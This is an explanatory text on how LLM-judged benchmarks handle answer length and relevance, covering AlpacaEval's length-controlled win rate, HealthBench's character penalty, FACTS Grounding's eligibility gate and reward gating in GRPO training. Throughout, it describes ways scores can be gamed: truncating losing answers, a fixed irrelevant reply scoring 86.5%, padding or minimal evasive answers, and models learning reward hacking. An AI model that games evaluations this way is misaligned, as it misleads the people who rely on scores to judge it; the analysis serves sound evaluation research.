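A length adjustment corrects the scores of answers that models have already written, whereas giving every model the same word limit, as DRBench Pro did, requires new answers. Researchers developed a length adjustment for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. Its LLM judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer beats the reference model's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

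AlpacaEval's first version did not correct for length because people, like the judge, tended to prefer longer answers in the designers' data. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

### What a request for detail was worth

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added an instruction asking models either for as much detail as possible or for the shortest answer that still contained everything necessary. GPT-4 Turbo was the reference model, so its ordinary answers have a 50% win rate by definition. Asking it for detail raised that rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

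The table gives win rates in percent before and after the length adjustment.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
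| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

Before the length adjustment, Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about the same with ordinary prompts. Adding one sentence asking for detail to only one model's prompt would have put Claude 2.1 almost nine points ahead, or GPT-4 more than seven points ahead.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

The adjustment estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the reference model's. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's past verdicts:

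probability of winning = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d/σ) + question)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The "model" term is the difference in general quality between the two models. The "question" term reflects how hard the question is for the reference model and how much that matters for the tested one. In the middle term, d is the model's answer length minus the reference answer's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. Because tanh flattens out, the first extra paragraph counts for much more than the tenth.

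The length-controlled win rate is the average probability, over all questions, that the judge prefers the model's answer when the length term is set to zero. Suppose that for one question the model and question terms add up to 0.1 and the length term is 0.5. The judge would prefer the model's answer with probability logistic(0.6), or 65%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(0.1), or 52%.

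For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the concise and detailed prompts shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. Dubois and colleagues summarise the improvement as a drop in relative variation across the three prompts, from 25% to 10%. In percentage points, the gap changed less for the other models. It fell from 15.2 to 12.1 points for Claude 2.1 and from 13.8 to 12.2 for the older GPT-4, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful. The experiment cannot separate that loss from length bias that the regression missed.

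The adjustment also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, while a Mistral model whose answers averaged 2,616 characters fell eight. The biggest falls were among open models trained on preference data, which fits the suspicion that some of them had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues compared the length-adjusted ranking with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the site's voters may also favour long answers.

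The correction created a new way to game the score. A developer could keep the answers that beat the reference at a similar length and cut all the others to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the model would win at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps φ small, so that the regression attributes losses to the model before attributing them to length. With the penalty, the manipulated answers still got 12.2%, more than three times the raw rate.

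They also tested two simpler corrections. The first averages the model's win rate on questions where its answer is the longer one with its win rate on questions where its answer is shorter. Truncation raised this score by 40.8 points. The second divides the win rate by a function of the length difference. Truncation raised that score by only 3.6 points, but the correction reduced the effect of the verbosity prompts less than the regression did.

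*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model giving the same irrelevant reply to every question could reach an 86.5% length-controlled win rate.

### The formula for HealthBench Professional

OpenAI published HealthBench Professional in April 2026. Its 525 cases come from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot, and each case has its own rubric (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, *MDIA*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that developers can use long answers to raise scores without making a model safer or more useful.

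The adjusted score is

s − c(length − 2,000)

where s is the ordinary rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1, length is the number of characters in the final answer, and c is 0.0000294. On a scale from 0 to 100, every 500 characters above 2,000 cost 1.47 points. Every 500 characters below 2,000 add the same amount.

For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.1 with answers averaging 3,228 characters. The 1,228 characters above 2,000 reduce the score by 1,228/500 × 1.47, or 3.6 points, to 60.5.

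To estimate c, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the change in score with length. This is better than comparing naturally brief models with naturally wordy ones, because the short and long answers come from the same model, with the same knowledge. The slope depends heavily on the benchmark. It is 2.99 points per 500 characters for the original HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard (a subset of difficult questions), and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, where models already score around 95, so longer answers can't raise the score much.

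OpenAI's system cards give no reason for choosing a threshold of 2,000 characters. Only the slope of the adjustment can affect how models rank, because changing the threshold moves every model's score by the same amount. With a threshold of 3,000, all scores on HealthBench Professional would be 2.9 points higher.

### How the adjustment changes rankings

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives raw and adjusted scores for eight models and says the models' prompts do not mention the penalty.

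| Model | Professional, raw → adjusted | Average characters | HealthBench, raw → adjusted | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 → 46.2 | 3,616 | 63.1 → 57.7 | 2,904 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 → 39.6 | 4,863 | 64.2 → 50.9 | 4,222 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 → 45.9 | 3,400 | 60.7 → 56.8 | 2,645 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 → 48.1 | 3,308 | 55.7 → 54.0 | 2,275 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 → 51.8 | 3,818 | 58.4 → 56.5 | 2,313 |
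| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 → 60.5 | 3,228 | 55.6 → 57.0 | 1,764 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 → 57.7 | 3,618 | 58.7 → 57.0 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 → 55.7 | 3,389 | 55.4 → 55.8 | 1,930 |

On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment lowers all eight scores but leaves their order unchanged. On the original HealthBench, it moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. GPT-5.6 Sol rises from seventh to a tie for second, helped by a 1.4-point bonus for answers shorter than 2,000 characters. Length affects the order more on the original HealthBench because the penalty is twice as steep and the raw scores are closer together. OpenAI considers the original HealthBench close to its limit for frontier models and recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress.

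The adjustment can also change the order of models from different companies on HealthBench Professional. With GPT-5-mini as the grader and no reasoning stage for either model, Claude Opus 5 scored 67.9 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 62.4 before adjustment, but 57.8 to Sol's 59.1 afterwards. Judging by the size of the penalties, Opus's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and Sol's about 3,100.

This reversal depends on the size of the length penalty. The two models would tie at about 1.19 points per 500 characters, and Opus would stay ahead with any smaller penalty. OpenAI derived its 1.47-point penalty from its own models, and Opus's answers were longer on average than those of any of the eight OpenAI models in the table. If extra text adds less to Opus's score than to an OpenAI model's, or adds less and less as answers grow, the formula penalizes Opus too much. The comparison supports only the narrower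 conclusion that Sol gets almost as many rubric points with much less text.

AlpacaEval's regression avoids both problems because it fits a separate φ for each model and lets the effect of length level off. But it estimates φ from natural variation in length between questions, and a model may write more on the questions it knows most about, which would mix the effect of length with that of knowledge. OpenAI avoids this by varying the verbosity setting. A correction could combine the two approaches by running each model at several verbosity settings and fitting a separate curve to each model's results, though this would cost more.

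### A benchmark that measured its own slope

Zhao, Yang and colleagues did part of this for a medical benchmark in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026). The score is the share of rubric points an answer earns, but an answer with a safety-critical error scores zero. A longer answer therefore has more chances to gain points but also a greater risk of losing them all.

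The team asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters to 1,905, and Qwen's from about 824 to 2,519. Both models' scores rose with length, so the safety rule did not cancel the advantage of longer answers.

The researchers took the equal-weighted average of four slopes. The average reasonably summarises how sensitive the benchmark is to length, but using it to correct scores would penalise one model too much and another too little if their slopes differed. OpenAI's threshold would not suit this benchmark either, because the materials are in Chinese, and 2,000 Chinese characters hold considerably more information than 2,000 English ones.

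The same work also reports score density, the score per 2,000 characters. Density favours brevity much more strongly than subtracting a length penalty does. An answer that earns 30% of the points in 500 characters has a density of 1.2, while one that earns 60% in 2,000 characters has a density of 0.6. A clinician who needed the information missing from the first answer would still prefer the second.

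### When longer answers are better

Suppose a doctor asks about a drug's dose, and a detailed answer adds that the drug is dangerous for patients with kidney disease. The rubric gives credit for the warning, which also makes the answer longer. When OpenAI measured how much scores rise with verbosity, useful additions like this would have raised the slope, along with lucky matches and padding. Subtracting the whole slope therefore removes credit for the useful additions too. OpenAI acknowledges that a longer answer can be better when the additional information is valuable, but its formula can't distinguish valuable additions from lucky matches and padding.

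The slope of a length adjustment can affect whether a model appears to improve. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on medical questions with answers written by another model, and all six then wrote longer answers. The largest, Apertus-70B, rose from 39.4 to 49.3 on HealthBench, a gain of about 10 points. After a length adjustment, it rose from 35.7 to 40.3, a gain of 4.6. Four of the six gains survived the adjustment, and the other two became significant losses.

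However, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a slope of 1.47, OpenAI's figure for HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's figure for the benchmark they used is 2.99. With that slope, Apertus-70B would score about 31.9 before training and 31.0 afterwards, so the gain would disappear. This recalculation is rough, because a different model graded the answers and neither slope comes from the models in the study.

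Other evidence suggests that the training did improve Apertus-70B. A panel of three LLM judges compared its answers with the original model's on 516 clinical cases, and it had a win rate of 89.7%. For this model, the judges' preference was nearly unrelated to how much longer its answer was. The judges may still have favored the longer answer by a similar amount in nearly every comparison, but length is unlikely to explain the whole result. On HealthBench, the model improved most on completeness and less on accuracy. The slope turns these gains into a small loss, so it probably removes credit for some real quality.

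The same tests show that length bias varies even for one judge. When the trained version of Gemma-3-27B was compared with MedGemma-27B, the correlation between length and preference was 0.13 with one judge and 0.14 with another. When the trained EuroLLM-9B was compared with its original version, the correlation was −0.14, meaning that the judge was less likely to prefer the trained model's answer when it was much longer. A fixed length penalty would have skewed that comparison in the wrong direction.

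### Writing to the formula

Developers can use a published length-adjustment formula to calculate exactly how much each character lowers a score. Cruz and Rey-Blanco used the formula to improve the HealthBench Professional score of MDIA, a system that passes each medical question through several Gemini-based steps. One version averaged 4,383 characters per answer and scored 61.7. The researchers then set a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters for the step that writes the answer, and had a checking step trim longer answers. The instructions said to cut wordy phrasing but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs. The average fell to 2,789 characters and the score rose to 62.7.

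| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average characters | 4,383 | 2,789 | −1,594 |
| Adjusted score | 61.7 | 62.7 | +1.1 |
| Length penalty | 7.0 | 2.3 | −4.7 |
| Implied raw score | 68.7 | 65.0 | −3.6 |

The last two rows follow from OpenAI's formula. The penalty fell by 4.7 points but the score rose by only 1.1, so the answers must have lost about 3.6 points on the rubric. Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the limit preserved the important content because the number of cases scoring zero fell from 83 to 80, but an answer can lose points on several criteria without falling to zero, and the implied raw score suggests that many did. Their tables also show a fall from 67.7 to 65.9 when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same answers, although a footnote calls this a rise.

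The 1.1-point increase is well within the margin of error, as the standard error was about 2.3 points. It still widened MDIA's lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's specialised system, which scored 59.0. The researchers chose the target length after seeing results on all 525 test cases, so the new score partly reflects tuning to the test.

The penalty is meant to encourage shorter answers, and a busy clinician might well prefer the new version. But OpenAI based the size of the penalty on how much extra text adds to a rubric score, not on how much clinicians dislike reading it. Losing 3.6 rubric points while cutting 1,594 characters counts as an improvement under this formula, but no clinicians judged whether it was one.

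Cruz and Rey-Blanco make a similar objection themselves. They point out that the penalty applies equally to references, caveats and contraindications that a clinician may need. They suggest asking clinicians to rate answers of different lengths, testing whether a curve fits better than a straight line, and leaving references out of the length count. They also want OpenAI to publish individual answers and uncertainty estimates, since the company runs the benchmark and competes on it.

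Developers can also exploit the formula by adding text. The length penalty for a 500-character paragraph is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional. If the paragraph might satisfy a criterion worth 10% of the rubric's points, adding it raises the expected score whenever the chance of success is above about 15%. On HealthBench Hard, where the penalty is steeper, the chance would have to be above 39%. A model trained against such rubrics could therefore still learn to add text that is unlikely to earn credit, although the penalty would discourage text with almost no chance of doing so.

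Because the stated formula gives a bonus for short answers, an empty reply that met no criteria, positive or negative, would get 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional, 12.0 on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.1's adjusted score was 25.4. Empty replies are unlikely in practice, and some negative criteria might penalise them for what they omit, but the bonus also goes to real answers that are short because they are incomplete. OpenAI could limit this by giving no bonus below 2,000 characters, or by giving it only to answers that meet the most important criteria.

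### What length cannot reveal

A length adjustment uses only the original score and the length of the answer, so two answers that match on both get the same adjusted score regardless of content. Suppose one 2,000-character answer explains why a bridge collapsed, and another of the same length gives the history of the river beneath it. If the original metric gives both full marks, as factual precision could, HealthBench's formula would leave both scores unchanged because both answers are exactly at its length threshold. Their scores would still be equal with a steeper slope or a better curve.

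A length adjustment does not change how the original metric scores relevance, even when that score is wrong. The original metric alone therefore determines whether the answer about the river scores badly.

Even with a good rubric, the length adjustment does not depend on what the additional text contains. HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for 500 additional characters, whether they discuss an unrelated disease or give a useful explanation that the rubric's writer did not think to include.

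## Disqualifying answers that do not address the request: FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark gives zero to an answer that ignores the question, however accurate the answer is. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which tests whether models can write long answers that stay within a supplied document.

Each of the 1,719 test cases has a document, a user's request, and an instruction to use only that document. One user asks for tips on saving money, and another asks for a summary of the complications in a study of older mothers. The documents average about 2,500 tokens and contain the information needed to answer. Google keeps 859 of the cases private so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

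An answer is grounded if the document supports everything in it that needs support. This rules out most unrelated facts, because the document doesn't mention them. A model can more easily exploit this standard by saying almost nothing. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully grounded but gives no reasons.

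### Two stages of judging

The original version uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. They first decide whether an answer adequately addresses the request. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), the post that announced the benchmark, an answer that doesn't address the request adequately is ineligible, even if it is factually correct.

Each judge receives the request, the answer and a baseline answer. It lists the instructions in the request, including any that the type of task implies, and ranks them by importance. It then rates each answer as meeting each instruction fully, partly or not at all, and gives a verdict of no issues, minor issues or major issues. The benchmark disqualifies an answer only if all three judges find major issues. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove the worst answers while keeping the focus on grounding.

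The second stage checks grounding. FACTS Grounding tested seven prompts and, for each judge, picked the one that produced labels closest to human labels. Gemini and GPT-4o label every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, such as a greeting. Under their prompts, they must be very strict and use outside knowledge only when it is trivial. Claude uses a simpler prompt that labels each sentence accurate or inaccurate. With any of the prompts, one ungrounded sentence fails the whole answer.

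A disqualified answer scores 0, even if all three judges find it grounded. Any other answer's score is the share of the three judges that find it grounded, so an answer that two judges accept gets 0.67. A model's score is its average over all the cases. No answer can score above 1, so adding facts to an answer that all three judges already accept does not raise its score.

### How disqualification changed the scores

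| Model | Before disqualification | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | 1 → 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3 | 74.2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.2 | 71.0 | 7 |
| o1-mini | 62.5 | 62.0 | 8 |
| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | 9 |

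Average scores fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Only the top two models changed places, and the gap between them was within the margin of error both times.

The drops understate how many answers the judges disqualified, because disqualifying an answer that had already failed the grounding check doesn't lower the score. On the private cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 6.4 points when Gemini judged grounding but by only 1.2 when Claude judged its own answers. Disqualification removes the same answers whichever model judges grounding, so unless one of the published figures is wrong, Claude must already have found most of those answers ungrounded.

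These results come from models answering normally, so they are weak evidence of how well the first stage would work on a model that had learned to be evasive.

### Agreement with human judgments

Jacovi and colleagues compared the eligibility judges with human labels on 450 answers. The published error rates imply that the labels split the answers into groups of 150 and 300. The smaller group must be the ineligible answers, because otherwise GPT-4o would have rejected 405 of the 450. The counts below follow from those rates.

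| Judge | Ineligible answers caught (of 150) | Eligible answers wrongly rejected (of 300) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 | 49 | 68.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39 | 37 | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 16 | 69.6% |

A judge that accepted every answer would have been right 66.7% of the time, so these judges were barely better. An answer is disqualified only if all three judges agree, so they could have caught at most the 29 ineligible answers (19%) that GPT-4o caught. They also could have wrongly disqualified at most 16 of the 300 eligible answers (5%). Blatant evasions like the one about revenue may be easier to catch than the typical ineligible answer in this test.

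The judges missed even more ineligible answers when the prompt also included the document, and Gemini caught only 12 of the 150. Jacovi and colleagues therefore used the prompt without the document for all three judges. Without the document, a judge can detect a vague answer, but it may not detect that a specific one leaves out the document's main point unless the baseline answer includes it.

Newer judges may do better. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared LLM judges' labels with the author's own hand labels on samples of answers. Of the 30 parts in the last sample, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the author on 20 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22. Most disagreements were about whether an answer had added to or overstated its source. Both the judges and the author could easily tell whether a part had been answered at all. An eligibility judge has to make a similar distinction, though the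 sample is tiny.

### The current version

In December 2025, Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle released the *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, which combines an updated FACTS Grounding with tests of answering from memory, using web search and answering questions about images.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes an update that keeps the same documents, requests and eligibility stage. The update replaces the original three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changes the grounding prompt. On 320 answers with human labels, the new judges scored about 65 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising grounded and ungrounded answers, compared with 53 to 60 for the original judges with the old prompt.

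The same two models now judge eligibility. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the models' eligibility judgments match people's, or what the scores were before disqualification, so it is unclear whether this first stage has improved. If disqualification still requires a unanimous verdict, it may have become more common, because only two judges now have to agree.

Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score in the new version, at 74.2, although much weaker models had scored above 80 in the old one. Stricter judging probably explains much of the difference. As a judge, GPT-5 accepted 73% of the answers that people considered grounded, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had accepted 99% with the old prompt.

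The image test has a stricter requirement. People list the essential facts for each question, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers enough of them and contradicts nothing. This requirement changed the ranking much more than disqualification did in FACTS Grounding. GPT-5 mini ranked first for avoiding contradictions, at 65.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fifth, at 58.8%. When answers also had to cover enough of the essential facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first at 46.9% and GPT-5 mini fell to 41.5%.

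The coverage judge caught 83% of the answers that people considered incomplete, but it also rejected 36% of those they considered complete. Checking answers against a list of required facts seems to catch more inadequate answers than the eligibility stage does, but also to reject more good ones, although the tasks and judges differ too much for a direct comparison.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that requiring coverage reversed the ranking of models. It tested explanations of Formula 1 race strategy and weather data, where a complete list of the relevant facts is available.

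### A gate compared with a relevance bonus

The eligibility stage is a gate that an answer must pass to get any credit. Meta's reward instead adds a relevance bonus to the rest of the score.

Suppose a metric gives one point per supported fact, and a user asks why a company's revenue fell. Answer A gives 8 facts that explain the fall. Answer B gives 40 facts about the company's history and never mentions revenue. The table shows their scores with two bonus sizes and with a gate, assuming the judge correctly identifies which answer addresses the request.

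| Answer | Supported facts | Score with bonus of 20 | Score with bonus of 50 | Score with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, addresses the request | 8 | 28 | 58 | 8 |
| B, does not | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Only the larger bonus puts A ahead, and B could regain the lead by reaching 60 facts. With the gate, B scores zero however many facts it contains.

A relevance bonus can rank answers as safely as disqualification does if it outweighs everything else in the score. A larger relevance weight could have done this in Meta's reward without the detail term. But an irrelevant answer would still earn some reward for its facts, which can matter in training.

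*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) explains how a secondary reward can determine what a model learns under GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If every answer fails at the main goal, the model learns from whichever answer scores highest on the secondary reward, however little weight that reward has.

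Suppose a model writes four irrelevant answers, and one of them earns 0.01 for its facts while the others earn nothing. The average is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so that answer gets an advantage of 0.0075/0.0043, or about 1.7. It would get the same advantage if its facts had earned 1 point, so training would push the model just as strongly toward irrelevant facts. With a gate, all four answers earn zero and the model learns nothing from them.

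Evidence from mathematics experiments supports using a gate. In *H$^2$R* (2026), a model earned 0.6 for a correct solution and up to 0.4 more for its intermediate steps, but nothing for a wrong solution. With this gate, its accuracy was 45.65%. Accuracy fell to 41.30% when wrong solutions could earn partial credit for their steps, and to 39.13% with no gate. The share of wrong solutions that scored well on their steps was 0% with the full gate, 18.7% with partial credit and 34.2% without a gate.

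A gate can also leave a model with too little to learn from, because if nearly every answer fails, nearly every reward is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, recommends gating secondary rewards instead of adjusting their weights, after a gate stopped reward hacking in one agent. When too few answers pass, it suggests fine-tuning on good examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. Both experiments also used a gate based on a reference answer, which is more reliable than an LLM judge's assessment of relevance.

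### What a gate costs and what it misses

Wrongly disqualifying an answer does more harm than wrongly withholding a bonus, because the answer loses all its credit. This is a particular risk when a document does not contain what the user wants. The right answer is to say so, but a judge that cannot see the document may mark this as evasion. The problem should be rare in FACTS Grounding, whose requests are supposed to be answerable, but it would matter if developers used the same disqualification rule elsewhere.

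A minimal answer can also pass. Suppose a company's report gives five reasons for a fall in revenue and a model states only the first. The judges may rate this as a minor issue or no issue. The short answer is then safer than a complete one because it makes fewer claims that could fail, as with the all-or-nothing reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed. Training a model on this score would encourage answers with just enough content to be eligible.

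LLM judges' biases affect both stages. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its notes on the dataset, *FACTS Grounding 1.0 Public Examples*, that the judges may be noisy. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers an average of about 3.2% higher than other models' answers, and used judges from three companies to reduce this bias. The current judges come from Google and OpenAI, so any remaining favouritism would help those companies' models but not Anthropic's.

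A gate does not stop padding in an answer that addresses the request. In the revenue example, answer A could add 100 facts about the company's history and raise its score from 8 to 108. FACTS Grounding does not reward such additions, because its score for each answer is capped, but it does not penalise them either. Sentences copied from the document are very likely to pass the grounding check. Removing padding would take a filter that judges each claim's relevance separately, and that filter would make errors like those Amatya and colleagues found in theirs.
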